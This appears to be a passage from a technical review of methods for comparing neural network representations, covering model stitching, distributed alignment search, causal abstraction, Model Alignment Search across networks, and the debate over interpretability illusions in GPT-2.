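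Many of these experiments use stitching in a way its supporters never proposed, because they train the map on a task that the receiver wasn't trained on. But stitching also failed to distinguish the colour and shape networks in the ordinary setting, with coloured digits, where both networks could solve the task.

### Activations the receiver never produces

Any measure of similarity should rate each layer of a network as most similar to itself. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether stitching does this. They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of whether a layer's closest match in another network is its counterpart at the same depth. They ran both tests on ten convolutional ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on the same small images. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer.

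| Measure | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch, task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Stitch, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

The transformers have twelve blocks, so a random guess would find the counterpart about 8% of the time. All the measures performed poorly on that test with transformers, but only task loss matching failed to match a layer to itself.

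Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the training was producing off-distribution activations, as in the hacking hypothesis. For each layer, they trained a detector to separate the activations produced by ordinary images from those produced by unrelated images. When they then applied it to the translated activations, in most cases the detector could separate these almost perfectly from the receiver's own activations, even though the hybrids were usually very accurate. The exceptions were mainly early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts.

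Training always started from the directly matched map, so the activations went off-distribution because the map was then optimized for accuracy. This happened even to some layers stitched to themselves, where the starting map was the identity and already a perfect match. Off-distribution activations therefore show that a stitch can succeed without using whatever similarity there is, not that the two representations differ.

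This fits the results on colour and noise. The sender has to supply separate clusters, and the map can then send each cluster to any place in activation space where the receiver outputs the desired answer, even if real inputs never produce activations there.

Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed stitch as evidence that two layers are not functionally similar. Smith and colleagues are more sceptical, because training may have missed a map that would have worked. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training sometimes got stuck when it started from random points, but worked consistently well when it started from the directly matched map. A failed stitch is therefore stronger evidence when training began from a good starting point than from a random one.

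### Repairs

The simplest repair is to use direct matching, which looks for the map T that minimises the average of

‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖

where f(x) is the sender's activation on input x and g(x) is the receiver's. Balogh and Jelasity found that it produced normal-looking activations whenever it reported high similarity. On benchmarks like those of Ding and colleagues, hybrids made this way were among the best measures in most settings.

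Running the hybrid can reveal a difference that the distance misses. Model A from the previous section has a topic feature of size 10 that has no effect on the output and a causal feature of size 1 that determines it. If the sender has only the topic feature, the best map recovers 400/404, or 99%, of model A's variance, so the remaining distance looks small. But the hybrid outputs 0 on every input, where model A outputs 1 or −1.

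Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore. Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed functional latent alignment as a compromise. They train the map so that the hybrid follows the receiver at the stitch and at every later layer except the output. The quantity to minimise is the average over those layers of

‖hybrid's activation − receiver's activation‖ / ‖receiver's activation‖

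Dividing by the size of the receiver's activation stops layers with large values from dominating. Hybrids trained this way agreed with the receiver more often than directly matched ones did.

Neither direct matching nor functional latent alignment fixes the problem that Smith and colleagues found. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender network on photographs with an added pixel pattern whose colour indicated the class. On photographs without the pattern, the sender did little better than chance. They stitched it into a receiver trained on the plain photographs and tested the hybrid on images with the pattern, which contained cues that both networks could use. At deep layers, the hybrid agreed closely with the receiver under every objective, including these two.

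Their own fix, invariance-aware stitching, also takes into account what the sender leaves out. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation at the stitch is almost the same as for x. The resulting image, x′, may have little else in common with x. They then train the map on these artificial images, with the intact receiver's response to x′ as the target, and test the hybrid on ordinary images.

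Suppose the sender represents only the pixel pattern. Then x′ needs to share only that pattern with x. The receiver's response also depends on the rest of the image, so its response to x′ is useless as a target, and the hybrid learns the wrong mapping and fails on ordinary images. If the sender and receiver ignore the same things, the receiver responds to x′ as it would to x, and the hybrid learns the right mapping. The targets have to come from the receiver rather than from the labels, because x′ keeps the label of x however the receiver responds to it.

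With this change, agreement between the pixel-pattern network and the ordinary one soon fell to chance as the stitch moved deeper. Among the other senders, the receiver itself did best, as expected, followed by a copy trained from different random weights and then by a network that had learned its features without labels. The method also largely stopped the map from exploiting cues that neither network had seen in training. And it revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist adversarial images (images with small changes designed to cause errors), which had appeared similar in earlier stitching experiments.

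Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only image classifiers and that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their results against. The artificial images are also a problem because they start as noise and may not resemble the inputs a network receives in use. Two networks could therefore score lower for disagreeing about inputs that don't matter in practice.

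### Stitching in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, worked out what stitching measures in terms of information theory. Usable information is the information about a task that a predictor of limited power can get out of a representation. In stitching, the predictor is the receiver's late part, h₂, either by itself or after one of the permitted maps s. Write Z₁ for the sender's activations, Z₂ for the receiver's and Y for the correct answers. The usable information about Y that Z₂ has and Z₁ lacks is then

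max(0, lowest loss of h₂(s(Z₁)) − loss of h₂(Z₂))

where the loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. This is the stitching penalty, set to zero if the hybrid beats the receiver.

A penalty of zero means that the sender's layer has all the information the receiver's layer has for this task, but the receiver's layer may lack information that the sender's has. For example, a layer's input can always stand in for its output, because the layer itself maps one to the other, but the layer may have discarded information that no map can recover. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good stitch in each direction and score a pair of layers by the worse one. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and found that stitches often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

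Their account may also explain the pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found. A late layer can feed an early layer because it holds the class of the image in a form that a simple map can use. An early layer also contains the information needed to work out the class, but a simple map can't perform the computation of the layers it would skip.

Stitching in both directions doesn't solve the problem of colour and shape. Smith and colleagues also stitched the shape network into the colour network, and the stitched network again beat the receiver's own accuracy at some layers. On that data both networks contain all the information about the correct answer, so they are functionally similar for the task by Almudévar and Ortega's definition. The definition concerns information about the answer, but Smith and colleagues care about which part of the input that information came from.

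The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of task. Almudévar and Ortega proved that if two layers are functionally similar for a fine-grained task, they are also similar for any coarser task derived from it. In their tests on images with 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones, the layers almost always scored higher on the broader classes. The most fine-grained task is to reconstruct the whole input. Two layers that are interchangeable for that task contain the same information about everything in the input, including colour and shape.

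### From geometry to stitching error

Direct matching suggests that layers with similar geometry should stitch well. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved a version of this. Let R be the receiver's own mean squared error, and let A be the mean squared error that remains after the best linear map has predicted the receiver's activations from the sender's. Let κ be a limit on how strongly the receiver's late layers amplify differences, so that two activations a distance d apart give outputs at most κd apart. Then

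stitched error ≤ R + κ²A + 2κ√(AR)

The right side equals (√R + κ√A)². Suppose R is 0.04 and A is 0.01. If κ is 2, the stitched error is at most (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16. If κ is 10, the upper bound is 1.44, which may rule out very little.

The bound allows a stitch to fail even when CKA is high. In the example with model A, the receiver makes no errors by itself and its late part amplifies nothing, so R is 0 and κ is 1. The missing causal feature makes the bound's A term equal to 1. The bound is therefore 1, which is also the hybrid's actual error, even though CKA between the two layers is about 0.99995. The quality of the stitch depends on how large the remaining mismatch is relative to what the receiver's later layers respond to, and CKA doesn't take those layers into account.

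Insulla and colleagues note that similar geometry limits the stitching error, but a low stitching error doesn't require similar geometry. Almudévar and Ortega saw the same one-way relationship in their comparisons. Layers that could reconstruct each other almost perfectly nearly always stitched well, but many layers that couldn't still stitched well.

They also show that if both networks have the same task and the receiver's last layer is linear, stitching just before that layer gives the lowest error that a linear output layer could reach on the sender's activations. The stitch is then a probe on the sender, and the receiver contributes nothing. This helps explain why the implausible hybrids in the experiments on noise and birdsong did best at the last possible layer.

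### What a successful stitch establishes

A successful stitch shows that, on the inputs tested, the sender's activations separate the cases the receiver has to separate, in a form that an affine map can use. *KLAS* (2026), which uses stitching to build more efficient networks, similarly interprets high functional similarity as a sign that the sender has enough information for the receiver's task, even if the geometry differs. A successful stitch doesn't establish that the two networks get this information from the same input features, or that the receiver processes the translated activations as it would its own.

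How much a successful stitch shows depends on how many distinctions the task requires. Sorting images into ten classes requires few, and noise grouped into ten clusters can supply them. Predicting the next token of arbitrary text requires far more, so a good stitch between language models would be stronger evidence of shared information. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching (2025)* uses stitching maps to carry features between language models. It found that affine maps between models of the same family did not recover the larger model's full performance.

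Researchers can also read too much into where a stitch works. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined early layers from one training stage of a language model to late layers from another, to locate a change in how the model judged texts after further training. The early layers were enough to carry the change into the other network. As the study points out, this doesn't show that the early layers compute it, and some hybrids' behavior did not fall between that of the two originals. Because a stitch replaces the whole activation, we also can't tell which part was responsible.

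## How do interchange interventions test one concept, within a model and between models?

An interchange intervention, unlike a stitch, can test a single concept because it replaces only part of the base input's activation with the same part of the source input's activation.

### Predicting the output of a swap

To judge whether the output after a swap is correct, we need a hypothesis about what the replaced part holds. For Stanford AI Lab's adding network from the first section, with inputs x, y and z, the hypothesis is that the network follows a simple algorithm that adds x and y, keeps z separate, and then adds z to the subtotal.

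With the base [1, 3, 5] and the source [4, 5, 6], swapping the subtotal should give 14. Other hypotheses about what the swapped activation holds mostly predict other outputs:

| What the candidate activation holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 14 |
| x | 12 |
| y | 11 |
| z | 10 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

An output of 14 therefore supports "x + y" over all the others. An output of 12 would fit both "x" and "y + z". The source [4, 5, 7] would distinguish them, since it gives 12 for "x" and 13 for "y + z". This is why researchers test many pairs of inputs.

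Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. With one source per swap, it is

IIA = (1/n²) Σ 1[N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)]

where the sum runs over all n² pairs of a base b and a source s. N(b ← s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, A(b ← s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. A network can be right on every ordinary input and still have a low IIA, if it reaches its answers by another route than the algorithm.

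### Swapping directions instead of units

Early work looked for concepts in particular parts of a network. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied networks that judge how the truth of one sentence affects the truth of another. For each step of a logical algorithm, such as working out how the sentences' object phrases relate, they searched the network for a representation with the same causal role. This search gets slow as networks grow, and it fails when a concept is spread over several units that also carry other concepts.

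A small example comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs. If h₁ holds the first input, then replacing its value on the base (0, 1) with its value on the source (1, 1) should change the first input to 1 and the output to "true". But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

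If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The hidden layer does encode the concept, but along a direction that doesn't align with any single unit.

The wrong guess would have been easy to miss, because the h₁ swap fails on only this one of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source. The swap's IIA is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. A network that always answered "false" would score 0.75, so an IIA means little without such a baseline.

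Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds the rotation by training:

1. Multiply the base activation and the source activation by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace chosen coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue from there.
4. Compare the output with the one the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

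In one line, the new activation is

h* = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to be swapped and a 0 for every other. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates.

### Same or different?

The main test of DAS used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

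Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then used DAS to test three hypotheses about it. They compared DAS with a brute-force search over groups of units, and with the choice of whole units closest to the directions that DAS had found. The scores for the first layer were:

| What the layer is supposed to hold | Best DAS result | Brute-force search | Closest whole units |
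|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network had learned the two intermediate decisions, but a search limited to units would have missed them. By the third layer, all DAS scores were close to 0.50, presumably because the network had already combined the decisions into an answer. These scores are the best of three training runs, measured on the training pairs.

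A subspace that holds both objects of a pair would also pass the test for "do they match?", because copying both objects copies their relation too. To rule this out, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the first pair's subspace to look for the identity of the first object. It scored about 0.50, so the subspace holds the relation without the objects.

The same check gave a different result in a language model, a version of BERT trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The first sentence entails the second because every taxi is a car, and a negation in both sentences reverses the direction. DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation could recover the identity of the word from inside that subspace with an IIA of up to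 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the entailment relation between them.

So a perfect IIA for a concept does not show that the network has computed that concept by that layer. The subspace may hold only the information that later layers use to compute it. Distinguishing the two cases required a second, finer hypothesis, and the need for one was not apparent from the first score.

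Because DAS searches for directions that give the desired result, Geiger and colleagues also tested it on networks with random weights. In small random networks, DAS could not raise IIA above chance. IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because DAS had more accidental structure to exploit.

### A test on a language model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights move toward 0 or 1 during training until each coordinate is either swapped or left alone.

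Alpaca's task was to say whether a price lay between two limits. It was right 85% of the time. The study compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly, so the answers alone could not distinguish them:

- Decide whether the price is above the lower limit, and leave the rest for the last step.
- Decide separately whether it is above the lower limit and below the upper one.
- Find the midpoint of the range and measure the price's distance from it.
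- Pass the whole range on as a single item and compare the price with it at the end.

Swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base has limits of $2 and $6 and a price of $1, and the source has limits of $3 and $7 and a price of $5. The right answer for the base is "no". Copying "above the lower limit" from the source should change the answer to "yes", because $1 is below the base's upper limit of $6. Copying the source's midpoint of $5 should leave it at "no", because $1 is $4 from that midpoint and the base's range extends $2 to either side.

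For the first two algorithms, IIA reached or exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, which is possible because a swap can correct an error. For the other two, it peaked at about 0.72, only a modest improvement on the score of about 0.60 from a random rotation. A random rotation scored 0.50 for the first two. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the two limits. The first algorithm's success is consistent with this because that algorithm is a less complete description of the second.

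### What causal abstraction theory adds

So far, "the network follows the algorithm" has meant that swaps give matching outputs. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when one causal system is a faithful simplification of another. In this theory, the network and the algorithm are each a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. An alignment assigns each algorithm variable its own group of network variables and a map τ that translates the group's values into values of that algorithm variable. Network variables outside these groups have no counterpart in the algorithm.

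The algorithm N* is an abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every aligned intervention i,

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = N*_τ(i)(τ(x))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. DAS fits this scheme if we treat the rotated coordinates as the network's variables.

In theory, a perfect score requires the network to agree with the algorithm under all possible interventions, which is how *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes an IIA of 1. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for hierarchical equality with three possible shapes, which allows 81 inputs. To verify the abstraction, they ran all 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and all 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network agreed with the algorithm in every case.

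A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers estimate IIA from a sample. The theory doesn't specify which swaps to include in the sample, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so IIA scores from different studies are not directly comparable. The theory also doesn't supply the algorithm, so researchers first propose one and then look for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

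Swaps are also limited because they insert only values that some input produces. In the network that rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, the rotated-back coordinates are always 0 or 1, so no swap can set one of them to 0.5, which has no counterpart in the algorithm. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, therefore distinguish interchange abstraction, which covers only values that the network itself produces, from the stronger constructive abstraction, which covers arbitrary values. Steering can push an activation to values that no input produces, so success with swaps doesn't guarantee that steering along the same direction will work.

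The theory allows for several correct descriptions of one subspace, because its translation maps can treat many different activations as one value. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a philosopher's example about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the target is crimson, saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because scarlet would have caused it too. In the BERT experiment, a map that merges all word pairs in which the first word entails the second gives a correct but coarse description of the subspace. The description "two words" is also correct, and finer. Which description counts as "the concept" depends on how much detail we want.

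### From one network to two

DAS compares a network with an algorithm written by a person. Grant's Model Alignment Search (MAS) compares two networks directly by copying part of an activation from one into the other.

Each network i has its own matrix Qᵢ, a rotation combined with an overall change of scale. The matrix turns the network's activation hᵢ into coordinates of which the first few should hold the shared information, and the others everything else. To copy from network j into network i, the method computes

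h* = Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − Dᵢ)Qᵢhᵢ + DⱼQⱼhⱼ]

where Dᵢ and Dⱼ select the shared coordinates. This is the DAS formula with a separate rotation for each network. If one network is wider than the other, the selection matrix gains rows of zeros or loses rows so that the sizes match.

The training target depends on what the shared coordinates should carry. If they should carry everything relevant to behaviour, the target is the continuation the sender would have produced. If they should carry one variable, such as a count, the target is the output that a causal model of the task gives when it combines the sender's count with everything else from the receiver's input.

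MAS uses one matrix per network, so ten networks need ten matrices, whereas stitching needs 90 maps, one for each ordered pair. If the swap covers all coordinates, MAS becomes a form of stitching, with Q₂⁻¹Q₁ as the map from the first network to the second.

For two networks, training averages the error over four kinds of swap: from each network to the other, and from each network to itself. The toy networks from the first section illustrate why the swaps within a network matter. Both have two units that equal 1 on threatening texts and 0 otherwise. The first outputs 3a and ignores b, while the second outputs 3b′ and ignores a′. Suppose the method wrongly pairs b with b′, and copies values from a threatening text into a run on a harmless one, which should raise the output from 0 to 3:

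| Direction | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | b's value goes into b′ | 3 |
| Second to second | b′'s value goes into b′ | 3 |
| Second to first | b′'s value goes into b | 0 |
| First to first | b's value goes into b | 0 |

The first row looks like a success, although b has no effect in its own network. The last row reveals the error without involving the second network. Including such swaps in training pushes each matrix toward coordinates that its own network uses.

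The table also suggests why Grant reports the IIA of the worst direction. On these texts, the four directions would average 50%, which might be mistaken for partial similarity. The worst direction scores 0, which is the correct result for a pairing that includes an inert unit.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Most of the experiments used small networks trained on counting tasks. In the basic task, called Multi-Object, a network reads up to 20 items and then a signal, after which it must produce one response token per item and stop. A trial counts as correct only if the network gets every predictable token right.

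The main networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a single hidden state. MAS aligned GRUs trained from different random seeds, both in their hidden states and in their embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. RSA gave the embeddings a low score, partly because it compared the two similarity tables using rank correlation. When Grant used ordinary correlation instead, the RSA scores rose to near the maximum.

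The opposite disagreement appeared between GRUs and two-layer transformers. Their hidden states were fairly similar by CKA and RSA, but swaps between them mostly failed. Earlier work on these transformers explains why. A GRU keeps a running count in its hidden state, so replacing the state replaces the count. The transformers recompute the count from earlier tokens at each step, so a new value at one position has little lasting effect.

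This is a clear case of similar geometry with different causal roles. It doesn't show that the transformers have no concept of number, because the swap that failed was at a single position. Grant also describes a stepwise version of MAS that replaces activations at every step up to a chosen point, which lets information pass between networks even when one of them keeps attending to earlier tokens. Whether two networks share a concept can therefore depend on how much of the computation we replace at once.

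### Why stitching succeeds with two dimensions

Grant then reduced the number of coordinates available for the swap. GRU hidden states have 128 dimensions, but both DAS and MAS could transfer the behaviour in the counting task with as few as 4. Stitching was almost perfect even with a map of rank 2, whose output spans only two dimensions.

The extra success is a warning sign, and some algebra explains it. In its rotated coordinates, the sender's activation is z₁ = (f₁, e₁), where f₁ holds what affects behaviour. The remainder, e₁, holds the behavioural null space, where changes don't affect the output, and any directions in which the activations never vary. Similarly, the receiver's activation in its own rotated coordinates is z₂ = (f₂, e₂).

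A stitching map W tries to make Wh₁ equal h₂. In rotated coordinates, this becomes

z₂ = Q₂WQ₁⁻¹z₁ = Xz₁

If f₂ is a single number, its value is therefore

f₂ = X₁₁z₁₁ + X₁₂z₁₂ + X₁₃z₁₃ + …

The sum runs over every coordinate of z₁, including those in e₁. Training an ordinary stitch does not push the weights on e₁ towards zero, so the map can use anything in e₁ that happens to predict the answer. That is how the stitch between the toy networks could rely on b, which lies in the first network's null space.

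MAS replaces only the shared coordinates, so the relation it looks for is

f₁ = f₂

with no term for e₁. This holds only if the two matrices separate f from e properly, which is what the swaps within each network are meant to encourage.

The two methods also differ in how much of the receiver's activation they replace. A stitch overwrites all of it, including e₂, so it needs only one workable activation for each outcome. MAS leaves e₂ as the base input produced it, so the inserted values must work alongside whatever is already there. This is harder, which helps explain why MAS needs more dimensions than stitching for the same behaviour.

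### Is every number the same concept?

Two networks may both keep track of a number without sharing the concept of number. Grant tested this with GRUs trained on variants of the counting task. In one variant, the network rounds the number of items to the nearest multiple of 3 before responding, and in another, it responds with the remainder after dividing that number by 4.

DAS aligned the networks for the basic, rounding and remainder tasks with algorithms that use a single numeric variable, so by that standard each network represents a number. But swaps between networks trained on different tasks did worse than they should have, given the DAS results, if the networks encoded numbers in the same way. Their numeric variables are therefore not freely interchangeable.

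An arithmetic task made the contrast clearer. The network receives the number of operations and a starting value, then computes the result step by step. With three operations and a starting value of 4, it might compute 4 + 3 = 7, 7 + 11 = 18 and 18 − 5 = 13. After the first step, it must keep track of both the number of operations left (2) and the running total (7).

Each of these variables aligned well between arithmetic networks. The number of remaining operations also aligned well with the count in the basic task, but the running total aligned less well with it. One possible reason is that the running total goes up to 20, while the number of operations goes up only to 10. When Grant restricted the total to values from 1 to 10, it aligned much better with the count, but still not as well as the number of remaining operations did.

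This fits the idea that these networks have different representations for a number that goes down by one at a time and a number that arithmetic can change by any amount. It also means the label "number" is too coarse to predict which swaps will work. As the range restriction shows, a low score can partly reflect a mismatch in the values tested, as well as a difference in how the networks represent them.

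### Toxic and nontoxic language models

In an experiment with larger models, Grant fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on either toxic or nontoxic text from three datasets. The broad definition of "toxic" covered text with any toxicity label, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and whichever of two responses people had liked less.

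Each model then continued 1,000 short passages, and Grant recorded its activations and the tokens it chose. For each swap, Grant ran the receiver up to some point in one passage, then replaced the shared coordinates of its activations with the sender's. Grant measured success by how often the receiver then predicted the sender's tokens.

Toxic models had a higher IIA with other toxic models than with nontoxic ones. But nontoxic models' IIA with one another did not differ significantly from their IIA with toxic models.

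Grant suggests that such comparisons might help diagnose a new model by measuring its similarity to models known to be toxic or safe. Based on these results, comparing it with a toxic model would help, because a toxic model should align with that reference better than a nontoxic one would. Comparing it with a nontoxic model would provide little evidence of whether the new model is toxic.

The experiment also does not isolate a concept of toxicity. The shared coordinates had to carry whatever the receiver needed to reproduce the sender's next tokens, including topic, grammar and style as well as toxicity. A higher score between toxic models could come from any of these. To test toxicity alone, a researcher would need swaps that should change only the text's toxicity, and a prediction of what the receiver would write after each swap.

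### Networks that allow no intervention, and other limits

Swaps in both directions require control over both networks. Researchers who compare an artificial network with a brain can often record the brain's activity but not change it precisely. Grant simulated this situation with two GRUs by omitting all training swaps into one of them.

Training on only the remaining swaps produced matrices that failed on swaps into the inaccessible network. The remedy was to add a training target that needs only recordings of that network's activations. If a swap should leave the network with a count of 3, for example, the method finds an activation recorded when its count was 3 and trains the matrices to bring the swapped activation close to it in distance and angle. With this addition, swaps into the inaccessible network worked better than with either of two stitching methods, and swaps in the other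 direction worked as well as with ordinary MAS.

Grant describes the tasks and models as simple and the results as a proof of principle. MAS is not guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity from the shared coordinates, and Grant tries to limit the problem by using few of them. A swap can also create an activation unlike those the receiver normally produces, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up. The experiments compared only two networks at a time. Adding more to the same alignment could help isolate what they all use, or it could make training harder.

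The version for inaccessible networks is also hard to check, because the only direct test of its alignment is to perform the swaps it was designed to avoid. In a brain, that would mean training the alignment on recordings, then stimulating the tissue to see whether the predicted behaviour follows.

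## When does a swap succeed between features that are not the same?

An interchange intervention can produce the predicted output even though the network never uses the swapped feature on ordinary inputs. The swap may activate a pathway that is normally inactive, or create an activation that no input produces. The alignment map may itself perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Several incompatible hypotheses may also predict the same outputs. Conversely, a swap can fail on a feature that the network does use.

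### The subspace illusion

Suppose a hidden layer has two units. The first is 1 on threatening texts and 0 on all others, but later layers don't use it. Later layers do use the second, but it is 0 on every text. Neither unit passes a swap test by itself. Copying the first unit's value from a threatening text into a harmless one changes (0, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on later layers. Copying the second unit's value also has no effect, because it replaces 0 with 0.

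Now swap along the diagonal between them, the direction (1/√2, 1/√2). The threatening text's activation (1, 0) extends 1/√2 along this direction and the harmless text's activation (0, 0) extends 0. The swap therefore moves the harmless activation by 1/√2 along the diagonal:

(0, 0) + (1/√2) · (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0.5, 0.5)

The second unit is now 0.5, a value that no text produces, and the output changes. This happens because the first unit differs between the two texts and the second affects the output, even though the network uses neither to detect threats.

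Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this effect an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their toy network adds a third hidden unit, h₃, which normally determines the output. On an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Replacing h₃ with its value from another input x′ changes the output to x′, as it should. A swap along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ gives the hidden units ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is again x′. IIA would be perfect for both directions.

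They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the kind of John-and-Mary sentences that Sun and Toneva used. To answer "Mary", the model has to register whether the repeated name, "John", came first or second. Swapping that information should make it answer "John". Researchers who had earlier traced the circuit for this task found that one MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) in the middle of it contributes almost nothing. MLP layers are a likely place for the illusion because, in GPT-2 small, each one compresses 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output.

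Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this layer's hidden activation and another in the residual stream, the running activation to which every layer adds its output. They also tried swapping only the part of each direction that later components read. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, each swap removed, and how often the swap changed the answer. A removal above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

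| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of the residual-stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping along the MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, although swapping the entire layer removed none. Most of the effect disappeared when the swap left out the part of the direction that nothing downstream reads. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. It was even possible to find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction doesn't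 depend on what the layer learned.

They expect the same result in most MLP layers between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. Such a layer's hidden activation will vary with the feature because its input does. Its hidden activation space will also contain a direction that can change the output as needed, because the compression step can produce any vector in the residual stream.

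Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the whole MLP activation had little effect. They use this to explain a finding by Hase and colleagues (2023), that researchers can edit a fact by changing one layer's weights even if that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. In the middle layers, an intervention along a single direction closely reproduced such edits, but it lost almost all of its effect without the unread part of the direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

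### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the term "interpretability illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a real feature can also fail the test of swapping only the readable part. In the toy network, the output reads the direction (0, 2, 1). The real feature h₃ = (0, 0, 1) splits into a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. By their calculation, swapping only the readable part changes it to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change.

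That calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output becomes 5. The readable part of the illusory diagonal points the same way, so it also gives 5. In a network with a single output number, the test can't distinguish the real direction from the illusory one. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part of the MLP activation has 768 dimensions.

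Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. A real representation will therefore usually have a part along such directions, and finding one is no reason for suspicion. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer exchanges the roles of the real and illusory directions, so their case depends on treating components such as MLP layers as meaningful units. They also argue that it would be strange if every MLP layer along the route contained strong features that happened to cancel out.

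The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues reproduced an IIA of about 4% for the MLP direction and 70% for the residual stream, and regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They note that a drop in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference for it without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

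The reply is strongest against the factual recall experiments. Each of those directions was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others, so it only had to make the model give the source's answer. The result with random MLP weights is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a search can find an influential direction in a layer that has learned nothing.

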